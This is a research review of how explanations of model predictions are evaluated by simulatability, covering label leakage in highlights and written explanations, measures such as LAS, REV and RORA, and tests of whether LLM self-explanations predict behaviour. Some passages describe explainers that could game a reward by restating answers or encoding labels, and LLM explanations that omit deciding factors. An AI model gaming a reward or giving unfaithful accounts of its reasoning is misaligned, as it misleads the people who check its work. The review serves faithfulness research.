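### Two ways to learn from a highlight

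Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways of training a student on highlights.

**Attention regularisation** pushes the student's attention towards the highlighted words. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · KL( α_exp ‖ α_student )

The target α_exp divides attention equally among the highlighted words and gives almost none to the rest. The student's attention weights are α_student, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

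**Multitask learning** gives the student a second task, which is to predict which words the explanation highlights. The loss is

L = −Σᵢ [ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) + log p(eᵢ | xᵢ; φ, θ) ]

where yᵢ is the teacher's label for review xᵢ and eᵢ is the highlight. The two tasks share the parameters θ, so what the student learns about the highlights can improve its classification. This also works for students that have no attention weights.

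As a check, they used film reviews in which people had highlighted the reasons for their own verdicts. The student was BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. With 600 reviews, attention regularisation raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, while multitask learning made almost no difference (75.2%). With 1,200 reviews, both methods helped. Randomly removing more words from the highlights tended to lower the student's accuracy (correlation −0.72).

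### Results on film reviews

The main experiment used IMDb reviews, a BERT teacher and highlights of 10% of the words. The table shows the simulation accuracy of students based on BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, and trained on different numbers of reviews.

| Explanations in training | Attention regularisation, 1,000 | Attention regularisation, 2,000 | Multitask, 4,000 | Multitask, 8,000 |
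|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Random | 90.6% | 92.4% | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| Trivial | 82.8% | 88.3% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 96.6% |

Attention highlights were the most useful in every column, followed by integrated gradients. LIME barely helped, although it had the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores for the same teacher. The student given the trivial explanation always did worse than the student given no explanations.

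With attention regularisation and 1,000 reviews, the trivial explanation lowered the student's score by 8.7 points, probably because it directs attention to the wrong words. In a 200-word review, the target is words 1 to 20 after a positive prediction and words 21 to 40 after a negative one. A student that can't yet predict the label can keep the penalty low by dividing its attention among the first 40 words, but it then gives little weight to the other 160, which may include the reviewer's verdict. Random highlights do much less harm because they favour no part of the review, so the student can best limit the penalty by spreading its attention evenly.

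Trivial explanations did even more damage to a BiLSTM with attention, an older type of network that processes text in both directions. With 1,000 reviews, they lowered its accuracy from 78.2% to 68.0%, while random explanations left it unchanged.

The low scores probably reflect which part of each review this code happened to mark, so they don't show that the protocol detected a code. A different code could mark the last tenth of a review for "positive" and the tenth before it for "negative". Reviewers often end with their verdict, so the second code might help the student by directing its attention to the end, even though it contains no more information about the teacher than the first.

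### The exception

The trivial explanation did better with a plain BiLSTM student, which has no attention weights and so can use only multitask learning. The table gives the results for 4,000 reviews. Marks show where Pruthi and colleagues report a significant difference from using no explanations (p < 0.05).

| Explanations in training | Accuracy | Gain over none | Gain over random | Marked significant against none? |
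|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | – | −4.7 | – |
| DeepLIFT | 74.8% | 3.7 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Random | 75.8% | 4.7 | – | No |
| Gradient × input | 77.0% | 5.9 | 1.2 | Yes |
| LIME | 77.1% | 6.0 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Gradient norm | 77.3% | 6.2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Trivial | 77.4% | 6.3 | 1.6 | No |
| Attention | 78.1% | 7.0 | 2.3 | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | 78.8% | 7.7 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Layer conductance | 79.5% | 8.4 | 3.7 | Yes |

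Pruthi and colleagues write that trivial explanations "do not outperform the control experiment" and conclude that the protocol is robust to this kind of gaming. That is right if "outperform" means a statistically significant gain. But the trivial explanation's gain of 6.3 points is larger than DeepLIFT's significant gain of 3.7. The larger gain could fail to reach significance if the results with trivial explanations varied more, but a lack of significance doesn't show that the gain was due to chance.

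Random highlights account for 4.7 of the 7 points that attention gained, which suggests that much of the benefit didn't depend on what the explanations contained. The student trained with DeepLIFT explanations did significantly better than the one with no explanations but worse than the one with random highlights, so its gain isn't evidence that DeepLIFT chose useful words.

One possible cause is that the student without explanations trained badly. A BiLSTM with attention reached 85.8% on the same number of reviews, and the plain BiLSTM reached 85.1% when trained on 8,000. A second task gives the network something to learn at every word, which may have helped it through a difficult stage of training. The trivial explanation may also have helped because it gives the label more weight in training. To predict whether this explanation marks the first or second tenth of a review, the student has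 to predict the label, so the second task repeats the first at many words without adding information.

With 8,000 reviews, the trivial explanation beat no explanations by only 0.6 points and did worse than random highlights and all seven real methods. It beat no explanations in 3 of the 14 combinations of student, training method and number of reviews, and only the 6.3-point gain was large. Under this protocol, this particular code therefore usually doesn't help the student, but a comparison with no explanations isn't enough to show that a method's content is useful.

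Written explanations can also help for unexpected reasons. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained small language models to give the answer first and an explanation second, so the explanation could affect the answer only through training. On a set of common-sense questions, explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-2 from 63.1% to 70.9%. Shuffling the words of each explanation still gave 69.6%, so the model can't have needed coherent reasoning. Replacing the explanation with 15 words similar in meaning to the answer gave only 63.8%, which suggests that hints about the label add little when the model is already trained on the label. In a separate test, meaningless filler tokens before the answer also improved accuracy, though never by as much as real explanations. These models learned the true label, so the results concern how explanations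 help learning in general, not how well they describe a teacher.

### Passing on the teacher's weights

Even if label codes don't work under this protocol, an explanation could list all of the teacher's parameters, and a student that copied them would have a simulation accuracy of 100%. Pruthi and colleagues prevent this by allowing only explanations in a form that people can understand, such as highlights, and by using students whose architecture differs from the teacher's.

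Highlights can still carry a lot of information. There are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 words out of 200, so one highlight can hold about 90 bits. That is enough to encode the teacher's labels on 90 other reviews, though far too little to encode the parameters of a large network. The student would have to decode the highlight to use this information, and ordinary training doesn't reward learning to do so. The risk would be greater if the student were a language model, or if the explainer and student had learned a code together.

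### Different students, different rankings

A method's score also depends on which model learns from its explanations and how that model is trained. DeepLIFT tied for second place when BERT-large learned by attention regularisation, and held second place alone when BERT-large used multitask learning. With BERT-base and multitask learning, it tied for last place with the trivial explanation.

Pruthi and colleagues compared the rankings of explanation methods from seven combinations of student and training method. The Kendall correlation between two combinations ranged from 0.28 to 0.89 and averaged 0.52, which means that two combinations put about 76% of pairs of explanation methods in the same order on average. Changing settings such as the learning rate and network size of one type of student changed the rankings much less, with an average correlation of 0.95. Pruthi and colleagues recommend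 averaging the results over several kinds of student and amounts of training data.

One of Pruthi and colleagues' main results was that students did better with integrated gradients than without explanations in all 14 cases. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) used the same general protocol with different students on IMDb reviews, and found that integrated gradients helped with 500 reviews but lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.8% with 1,000. The teacher and the way students learned from the highlights were also different, so the highlights may have been worse or just harder for these students to use.

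### People as students

People can also be the students, but the evidence that explanations help them is mixed. Pruthi and colleagues' small study with crowdworkers was inconclusive, and they suggested letting people question the model instead of showing them fixed examples. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) tested a similar approach, letting participants edit texts during training and see how the model's prediction and explanation changed. Participants still predicted the model's output on new examples only slightly better than chance, and explanations didn't help, even for simple linear models.

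*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) found clearer benefits in a study of 1,150 people. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with a classifier's predictions, then predicted its output on seven new images without explanations. One classifier told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. After the last session, people who had studied Grad-CAM explanations were right about its output 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had studied no explanations. Some explanation methods also helped on a task with leaves, but none helped on a third task, in which the classifier often confused two kinds of fox.

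Another control group saw highlights computed from the image without the classifier, to test whether any highlight would help by making people pay more attention. This group did slightly worse than the group without explanations on the husky and fox tasks and slightly better on the leaves. The gains from Grad-CAM are therefore unlikely to come from extra attention.

Withholding explanations also seems to change how people approach the task. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023), 16.7% of the users who had explanations during the test said they only read the explanations. None of the users who had explanations only in training said this, and most of them described looking for similar examples or general patterns.

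### Useful explanations and faithful ones

An explanation can help a student learn the task without accurately describing how the teacher works. For example, Hsia and colleagues' word-frequency method uses only the predicted label from the teacher. But its table of words typical of each label comes from a large set of reviews, so a student with only 1,000 reviews could learn from it which words tend to matter. The student would then judge sentiment better, and would therefore agree more often with any accurate teacher. Pruthi and colleagues did not test an explanation of this kind.

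The teacher was right on 93.5% of reviews, so a student with perfect judgement but no knowledge of the teacher would agree with it about 93.5% of the time. Improvements up to that level could come entirely from learning the task. The best BERT-base student agreed with the teacher 96.6% of the time, so it must have learned to reproduce some of the teacher's mistakes. But the student trained without explanations reached 94.9%, so it had learned some of those mistakes from the teacher's predictions alone.

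The test would be clearer if the teacher model relied on unexpected features. The newsgroup classifier, for example, relied on words such as "Posting", so highlighting those words would teach a student more about the classifier than highlighting sensible religious words. The husky classifier is a similar case, and explanations helped people most there.

A faithful explanation can also fail to teach. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness by deleting highlighted pixels and found that the scores did not predict which methods helped people. If anything, methods with higher scores were slightly less useful. The researchers suggest that highlights failed on the foxes because they show where the classifier found its evidence but not what it found there. An outline around an ear, for example, doesn't show which feature of the ear mattered.

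The protocol also can't evaluate a single explanation. It gives a method an average score after a student has learned from many examples. If a classifier rejects someone's loan application, that person needs to know whether the explanation of that decision is right, and a method with a high average score may still explain it incorrectly.

### Training explainers to teach

Pruthi and colleagues suggested training explainers to do well on their measure, and Fernandes and colleagues built a method that does this, called SMaT. Its explainer combines the teacher's attention heads, each of which produces a separate set of attention weights. The student first takes a training step using the explanations. SMaT then adjusts how much each head counts so that the student will make fewer errors on examples without explanations.

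With 500 IMDb reviews, students agreed with the teacher 81.7% of the time without explanations, 83.0% with explanations from a simple average of all the heads, and 91.5% with SMaT. With 2,000 reviews, the figures were 84.8%, 90.1% and 92.8%. Gains were much smaller on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, where SMaT raised agreement from 81.2% to 83.1% with the smallest training set.

The simple average is a useful control because it has the same form as SMaT's explanations, and SMaT's lead over it shows that the choice of heads matters. Fernandes and colleagues did not compare SMaT with random or trivial explanations. SMaT has little capacity to learn a code, since it sets only 48 weights for this teacher and uses the same ones for every review, but a more flexible explainer would have more capacity. SMaT's highlights also matched human ones better than the other methods' highlights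 did, though Fernandes and colleagues warn against judging explanations by this kind of test alone.

Leakage can return if the training reward is calculated with the explanation visible. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a language model to explain known solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They rewarded it according to how probable the correct solution was to a student model that had seen the explanation. As they point out, the explainer could earn this reward by repeating the solution, so they subtracted a penalty for explanation steps that the student would find unlikely given only the question. Students with 7 billion parameters trained on these explanations averaged 49.5% on three tests of new problems, compared with 46.6% for students trained on solutions from a much larger model. The aim was to teach the subject,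 so the result doesn't show whether the explanations describe the explainer's own reasoning.

Another option is to show the explanation but ask about a different input. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a model when its written reasoning helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a related question. The comparison predictor is given the original answer but not the reasoning, so reasoning that only restates the answer gives no advantage. On general questions, the training improved prediction accuracy by about 2 points.

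*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared this approach with the student-teacher protocol, using models that answer questions about a passage. In the first test, a language-model judge saw the explanation of one answer and predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. Naming the most influential sentence raised the judge's exact-match score by 10 to 17 points, and step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24. In the second test, a smaller student model trained on the answers and explanations, then answered without explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning helped the student consistently, and the benefits of naming influential sentences or words did not appear in this test.

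Much of the information in the reasoning was about the passage rather than the particular model. Reasoning from Llama 3 improved the judge's predictions of Llama 3's answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

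## How is leakage controlled in written explanations?

Researchers control leakage in two main ways. Some try to remove the label's contribution from the score, which is difficult because a good argument for an answer usually reveals the answer. Others test whether the explanation of one answer helps predict the model's answers to different questions, since repeating the first answer is much less useful there. Most recent studies of language models take the second approach, but their results vary a lot with the evaluator and the questions used.

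### Why prose gives the label away

A written explanation can contain any text, including the answer, whereas a highlight can contain only parts of the input. For example, an explanation that begins "The answer is B because..." leaks the predicted label.

The form of an explanation can also leak the label. The e-SNLI dataset adds written explanations to the sentence pairs of SNLI, which are labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, note that most explanations in this dataset follow a template tied to the label, such as "A implies B" for entailment. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, give other examples, including "You can not infer they are at church" for neutral and "A girl is not a boy" for contradiction. Someone who had never seen the sentence pairs could guess the labels from these explanations.

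"A girl is not a boy" reveals the label, but it is also the right reason if one sentence describes a girl and the other a boy. Rejecting every explanation that reveals the label would therefore exclude many good ones. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations reveal the answer about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and about 85% of the time in CoS-E, a set of explanations for multiple-choice common-sense questions. They don't consider this a fault, and try to measure what explanations contribute besides the label.

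### Scoring leaking explanations separately

Their measure is called leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS. It concerns the predicted label and works as follows:

1. An evaluator, the language model T5-Base, learns to predict the explained model's answers from inputs and explanations. The training sometimes hides one or the other, so that the evaluator can work from either alone.
2. For each test example, the evaluator predicts the answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both.
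3. If the evaluator is right from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking.
4. The gain for an example is 1 if adding the explanation to the input turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise.
5. LAS is the average gain among leaking explanations plus the average gain among non-leaking ones, divided by two.

In symbols, with x as the input, e as the explanation and ŷ as the predicted label,

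gain = 1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]

LAS = ½ (average gain if leaking + average gain if not leaking)

where 1[·] is 1 if the evaluator predicts ŷ correctly and 0 otherwise. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the evaluator's accuracy by 25 points, while the other 20 raise it by 5 points. The ordinary gain is 21 points, but LAS is 15, because the two groups count equally.

The test in step 3 doesn't show whether the evaluator got the answer from a restatement of it, from real evidence or by luck. Both datasets offer three possible answers, so an evaluator that learned nothing from an explanation would still be right about a third of the time. If it guessed at random whenever an explanation didn't reveal the answer, a measured leakage rate of 85% would mean that only about 78% of the explanations revealed it.

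Step 3 can also miss a leak that depends on the input. The explanation "It is the option with the fewest letters" gives away the answer only to a reader who has the options, so LAS would count it as non-leaking and give it full credit.

### What LAS found

Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those of four T5-based systems. "Reasoning" systems write an explanation from the input alone, while "rationalising" systems also receive the answer they are explaining. In a serial system, the model that chooses the answer receives the explanations as part of its input. In a multitask system, one model learns to answer and to explain as separate tasks. The table shows the evaluator's accuracy when given both the input and the explanation, with ± marking the 95% confidence interval.

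| Explanations | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI LAS | CoS-E accuracy | CoS-E LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.4% | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 90.1% | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| Multitask, reasoning | 93.7% | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 ± 3.6 |
| Multitask, rationalising | 100.0% | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 92.3% | −1.3 ± 4.0 |
| Serial, reasoning | 93.9% | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 82.2% | 3.8 ± 1.8 |
| Serial, rationalising | 99.8% | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 88.5% | 10.3 ± 3.4 |

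The adjustment makes a large difference. On CoS-E, the multitask rationalising system had the highest accuracy, even above the human explanations, but its LAS was slightly negative. The serial rationalising system came closest to the human LAS on CoS-E and exceeded it on e-SNLI, though the intervals on that dataset overlap.

The scores also depend on the evaluator. When RoBERTa-Large replaced T5-Base on e-SNLI, the score for human explanations fell from 4.3 to −1.1. Retraining the models from different random starting points usually changed the scores less, but the multitask reasoning system's e-SNLI score went from −15.8 to −5.6 in one run and −4.7 in another.

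### Checks with people

Three of the researchers acted as the evaluator on 600 examples. Their judgements of which explanations leaked had a correlation of 0.53 with T5's, and their gains had a correlation of 0.29 with T5's. T5 classed 214 explanations as non-leaking, but the researchers recovered the answer from 87 of them. Some of the 87 may have been lucky guesses, but T5 probably missed leaks in many of the 214 explanations.

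Crowdworkers also rated explanations on a five-point scale for how well they supported the answer. Their ratings did not follow LAS. The best predictor of a rating was whether T5 could recover the answer from the explanation alone, which was associated with ratings 0.21 points higher on CoS-E and 0.27 higher on e-SNLI. People may prefer leaking explanations because clear arguments tend to state their conclusions, so ratings can't replace a control for leakage.

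### Training against leakage

Hase and colleagues then trained the multitask systems together with the evaluator, in a game that rewards the explainer with

α log p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) log p(ŷ | e)

The first term rewards an explanation that helps the evaluator when it also has the input. The second penalises an explanation that reveals the answer by itself. The weight α was 0.8 for CoS-E and 0.9 for e-SNLI, so the reward counted more than the penalty.

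The game reduced the rationalising system's leakage on CoS-E from 85.6% to 75.2%. The system's LAS rose from −1.3 to 3.1, but this rise was not statistically significant. Only one of the four changes in LAS was significant, a rise from −15.8 to −10.1 for the reasoning system on e-SNLI. But the two other runs of that system without the game scored higher, at −5.6 and −4.7, so the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. A second version of the game, based on reinforcement learning, was unstable.

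### When almost every explanation leaks

Pruthi and colleagues object that LAS is undefined if every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is then empty. They add that if all but one leak, the score is high, even though the explanations are trivial.

Suppose 999 of 1,000 explanations state the answer, and the evaluator is right 70% of the time without them. With them it is always right, so the leaking group gains 30 points. The one remaining example makes up half the score:

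| Effect of the one non-leaking explanation | Its gain | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| A right prediction becomes wrong | −100 | (30 − 100) / 2 = −35 |
| No change | 0 | (30 + 0) / 2 = 15 |
| A wrong prediction becomes right | +100 | (30 + 100) / 2 = 65 |

The score is therefore unstable rather than always high, but the objection is largely correct. If the remaining explanation is useless, the most likely result is "no change", and a score of 15 would narrowly beat the human explanations for CoS-E.

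The middle row also shows a problem that a larger non-leaking group wouldn't solve. If 800 explanations state the answer and the other 200 contain nothing useful, LAS is still 15. Splitting the examples into groups stops a method from raising its score merely by leaking more often, but each leaking explanation still gets credit for the answer it reveals, so LAS only halves the reward for stating the answer.

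Hase and colleagues had already noted that a small non-leaking group widens the confidence interval. On a second e-SNLI split, the multitask rationalising system scored 2.7 ± 8.6, which is too uncertain to trust. They also divided the examples into as many as 100 groups by the estimated probability of leakage, and the scores typically changed by less than a point. More groups wouldn't help if every explanation clearly stated the answer, since all the examples would belong to the same group.

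Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) encountered the undefined case in *RORA*, when they calculated LAS for two sets of explanations that all ended with the answer and got no score for either. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) suggests that LAS may still be better than the ordinary gain in accuracy, which was −13.1 points for the paper's generated CoS-E explanations, but it leaves that comparison to future work.

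### Subtracting a restatement of the answer

Chen and colleagues compare each explanation with a sentence that only combines the question and the answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", this sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Their score, REV, measures how much the explanation adds to it:

REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

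Here y is the answer, r is the explanation and b is the restatement. Two versions of T5-Large, g and g′, estimate the probability of the answer with and without the explanation, respectively. If the explanation raises the probability from 50% to 90%, REV is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. An explanation that adds nothing scores zero, and one that points to another answer scores below zero.

The label can be the true one or a model's prediction, but both evaluators are trained on true labels and human explanations. Human explanations scored 1.39 on QuaRTz (questions about how one quantity affects another), 0.79 on ECQA (common-sense explanations, more careful than CoS-E's), 0.24 on CoS-E and 0.08 on e-SNLI. T5's explanations for the true CoS-E answers scored 0.41, well above the human ones. This is plausible because CoS-E's human explanations are known to be poor.

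On ECQA, Chen and colleagues compared REV with LAS and with RQ, the ordinary gain in accuracy on the true label. RQ comes from *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) and doesn't adjust for leakage. LAS and RQ gave high scores to the bare restatements, while REV gave them low ones. People also rated four kinds of explanation for 230 questions. REV ranked the four in the same order as people did, while LAS and RQ reversed the bottom two.

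An explanation can get a high REV by adding information that supports a wrong answer. Step-by-step explanations from two older language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, had average scores of 0.92 and 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%. This is appropriate because REV measures support for the predicted label, but a high score doesn't show that the added information influenced the prediction.

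Jiang and colleagues point out that if the restatement already reveals the label, an explanation can score almost nothing after the subtraction. When the evaluator assigns the right label a probability of 98% from the restatement alone, no explanation can score more than 0.02. This matters less for the mushroom question, where the evaluator still has to identify which word was the answer. But an e-SNLI restatement such as "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach" clearly signals entailment. The low e-SNLI scores could therefore reflect poor explanations, as Chen and colleagues conclude, or a baseline that leaves little room for improvement.

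### Training an evaluator to ignore leaked labels

RORA, the method by Jiang and colleagues, tries to make the evaluator ignore the words that leak the label:

1. A small model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. Integrated gradients then identify the words it relies on across the whole dataset. The model is deliberately simple, so that it will find obvious clues but not follow an argument.
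2. A language model rewrites those words once for each possible label. An explanation that ended with "The answer is True" might now also have a version that ends with "The answer is False", while the true label stays the same.
3. The evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on words that predict the label in one version but not in another.
4. The score is the average log probability this evaluator gives the label, minus that of an evaluator with only the question.

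The main test used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. One question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation lists facts, including that he is a person and that people can ride horses. A good measure should give these facts about the same score with or without "The answer is True", and give that sentence a low score on its own.

| Measure | Facts | Facts plus answer | Restated question | Answer only |
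|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without leakage controls | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Only the full version of RORA works as intended. Its controls cut the bare answer's score by about 94% but hardly change the score for the facts. REV gives the bare answer its highest score, perhaps because "The answer is True" states the label more directly than the restated question does.

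On ECQA, where each question has its own answer options, RORA scored the human explanations at 1.30 and the bare answers at 0.03. REV also correctly scored the explanations higher, at 0.284 against −0.010. LAS wrongly scored the bare answers higher, at 0.506 against 0.365 for the explanations.

Jiang and colleagues also used RORA to score explanations from four language models on 229 StrategyQA questions. GPT-4 scored highest (0.283), followed by GPT-3.5 (0.253), Llama 2 (0.100) and Flan-T5 (0.061). Human ratings of how much new information the explanations provided produced the same order. For individual explanations, the correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV.

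Without the leakage controls, GPT-4's explanations scored 0.501, so the controls removed more than two-fifths of their score. Some of the lost score probably came from stating the conclusion. But some may have come from real evidence, because a small model that detects words associated with a label can't distinguish a good reason from a leak. It would also miss a leak like "the option with the fewest letters", because it is given only the explanation, not the options.

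RORA gave similar rankings over a fairly wide range of settings, but not at the extremes. Restated questions still received some credit when the threshold for suspicious words was too high, and every explanation scored close to zero when the penalty in the third step was too strong.

### Should a bare label score badly?

By contrast, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) argue in *FRAME* that a good measure should give its highest score to an explanation that consists only of the predicted label. They want to measure whether an explanation is consistent with the prediction, and no explanation is more consistent with it than the label itself. RORA fails by this standard because it gives such an explanation a low score.

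They found that existing measures often broke this rule because the evaluators relied on knowledge from earlier training on other text. Evaluators without such training did 41.7% better on average in a test of the rule.

Checking consistency can catch a model that answers A and then argues for B, but an explanation can be consistent with a prediction without explaining it. Chan and colleagues accept that consistency can't fully capture faithfulness or plausibility. LAS, REV and RORA are meant to measure what an explanation adds, so scoring a bare label is a useful way to test them.

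### Predicting answers to other questions

Testing an explanation on a different question avoids the need to separate the label from the rest of the explanation. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. For example, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. An observer would expect it to also answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it does, the explanation helped the observer predict the model's answer, even though that answer is false.

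This design exposes explanations that only encode the first answer. For example, "It is the option with the fewest letters" helps with other questions only if the model tends to choose the shortest option, in which case the explanation is useful. In the protocol that withholds explanations at test time, the observer has none to apply, whereas here the observer has one from another example.

The test has four steps:

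1. Language models write follow-up questions that the explanation should help to answer, ten for each explanation in StrategyQA.
2. An observer decides what answer the explanation implies for each one, using common knowledge to fill gaps. If it implies no answer, the question doesn't count.
3. The explained model answers the remaining questions.
4. Precision is the share of these answers that the observer predicted correctly.

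A second score, generality, is 1 minus the average similarity between the follow-up questions that count. It is needed because an explanation could get high precision by covering only a few very similar cases. About 41% of the StrategyQA follow-ups did not count because the explanation implied no answer to them.

The task in the second dataset, Stanford Human Preference, is to identify which of two replies to a post people preferred. Humans made the predictions for StrategyQA, and GPT-4 made them for the preference task.

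| Explained model | When it explains | StrategyQA precision | Preference precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Before answering | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | After answering | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | Before answering | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4 | After answering | 83.9% | 91.5% |

Explaining before answering made no clear difference. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation (correlation 0.012). In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find.

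As a check, Chen, Zhong and colleagues forced a model to explain the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect very bad explanations. But an observer who ignored the explanation and expected the stated answer again would also do worse when that answer was wrong, so the check doesn't show how much of the drop came from the reasons given.

The main results also include no predictions made without explanations. If four out of five follow-up questions have the same answer as the original question, an observer who always repeats that answer will score 80%. In the preference results, when GPT-4 predicts its own choices, it may succeed by making the same judgement again.

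### Adding a baseline without explanations

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* controls for leakage by comparing an observer's predictions with and without the explanation. In the first phase, the observer sees the original question, the model's answer and a follow-up question. In the second, the observer also sees the explanation. Restating the answer adds no information, because the observer already had it in the first phase.

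The 28 human participants predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Without explanations, they were right 82% of the time when the follow-up question only changed a word, such as "all" to "some", but only 36% of the time when it changed an assumption behind the original question. A precision of 80% is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline for the same questions.

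Language models gained far more as observers, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The models could abstain, and the weaker model's accuracy without explanations was only 40.5% on one type of yes-or-no question, so some of its gain may have come from answering more often.

The paper also measured how often the observer repeated the original answer. Explanations usually made this less common, especially when that answer was wrong. In one condition, the rate at which the weaker model repeated GPT-4's wrong answers fell by 30 points. With changed assumptions, the rate fell by at most 2 points, and in one condition it rose slightly.

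### Controlling for explanations in general

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a larger test with 18 language models from 2025. They used seven datasets of structured records, such as descriptions of patients or employees. The follow-up to each question was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five language models, four of which were also among the 18, predicted the answers with and without the explanation, and always saw the original answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

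normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 out of a possible 27.5 points, or about 35%. Scores for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%.

Any sensible explanation might help, even if it doesn't describe the model's own reasons. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that gave the same answer.

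| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were more useful than another model's, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other model's explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain from the model's own.

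The shared part can still be faithful. If two models both predict heart disease mainly from age and chest pain, an accurate explanation of one will also describe the other. But only the difference between the two columns, 2 to 4 percentage points, is specific to the model being explained.

Explanations may also help by making evaluators less likely to predict that the answer will change when it doesn't. The five evaluators made this error at rates from 17% to 39% without explanations and from 12% to 20% with them. A firm argument for the original answer might have a similar effect on its own, so a useful extra control would be a confident restatement of the answer with no reasons.

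Despite the average gains, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five evaluators to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. Its explanation had left out something that affected the answer, as Llama 3's highlights did when they omitted the deciding sentence. On these dilemmas, the average normalised gain was only 6%, and Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions significantly worse.

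### Stronger evaluators gain less

Evaluators that predict well without explanations have less room to improve with them. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised the weakest evaluator's accuracy by 11.9 points, from 65.0% to 76.9%, and the strongest evaluator's by 4.8 points, from 79.4% to 84.2%. These gains are about 34% and 23% of the possible improvement, so limited room for improvement doesn't fully explain the strongest evaluator's smaller gain.

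*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that ordinary explanations did not help evaluators predict how a model would behave if its prompt changed. It examined unusual behaviour and mistakes by two Qwen models in response to open-ended prompts. The five evaluators ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The baseline was the same evaluator with the full transcript but no explanation.

The paper then tested explanations from further-trained versions of the Qwen models. These explanations helped the weaker evaluators but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models confidently described specific changes that would alter their behaviour, but were often wrong. A weak evaluator may still do better with an unreliable explanation than with its own guess, while a strong one loses accuracy by trusting it. If the study had used only weak evaluators, the training would have appeared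 to improve the explanations.

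## Which controls should a benchmark run?

A benchmark that scores explanations by how well they predict a label should compare them with no explanation, with random explanations and with explanations built to encode the label. These baselines show whether the benchmark rewards leakage. A test on the selection alone and a test that swaps selections between examples help show whether a particular explainer leaks.

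### Record what the explainer and evaluator can see

As a first step, which needs no experiment, researchers should record whether each explainer receives the true label, the predicted label or neither. An explainer that receives neither can still leak by encoding its own prediction.

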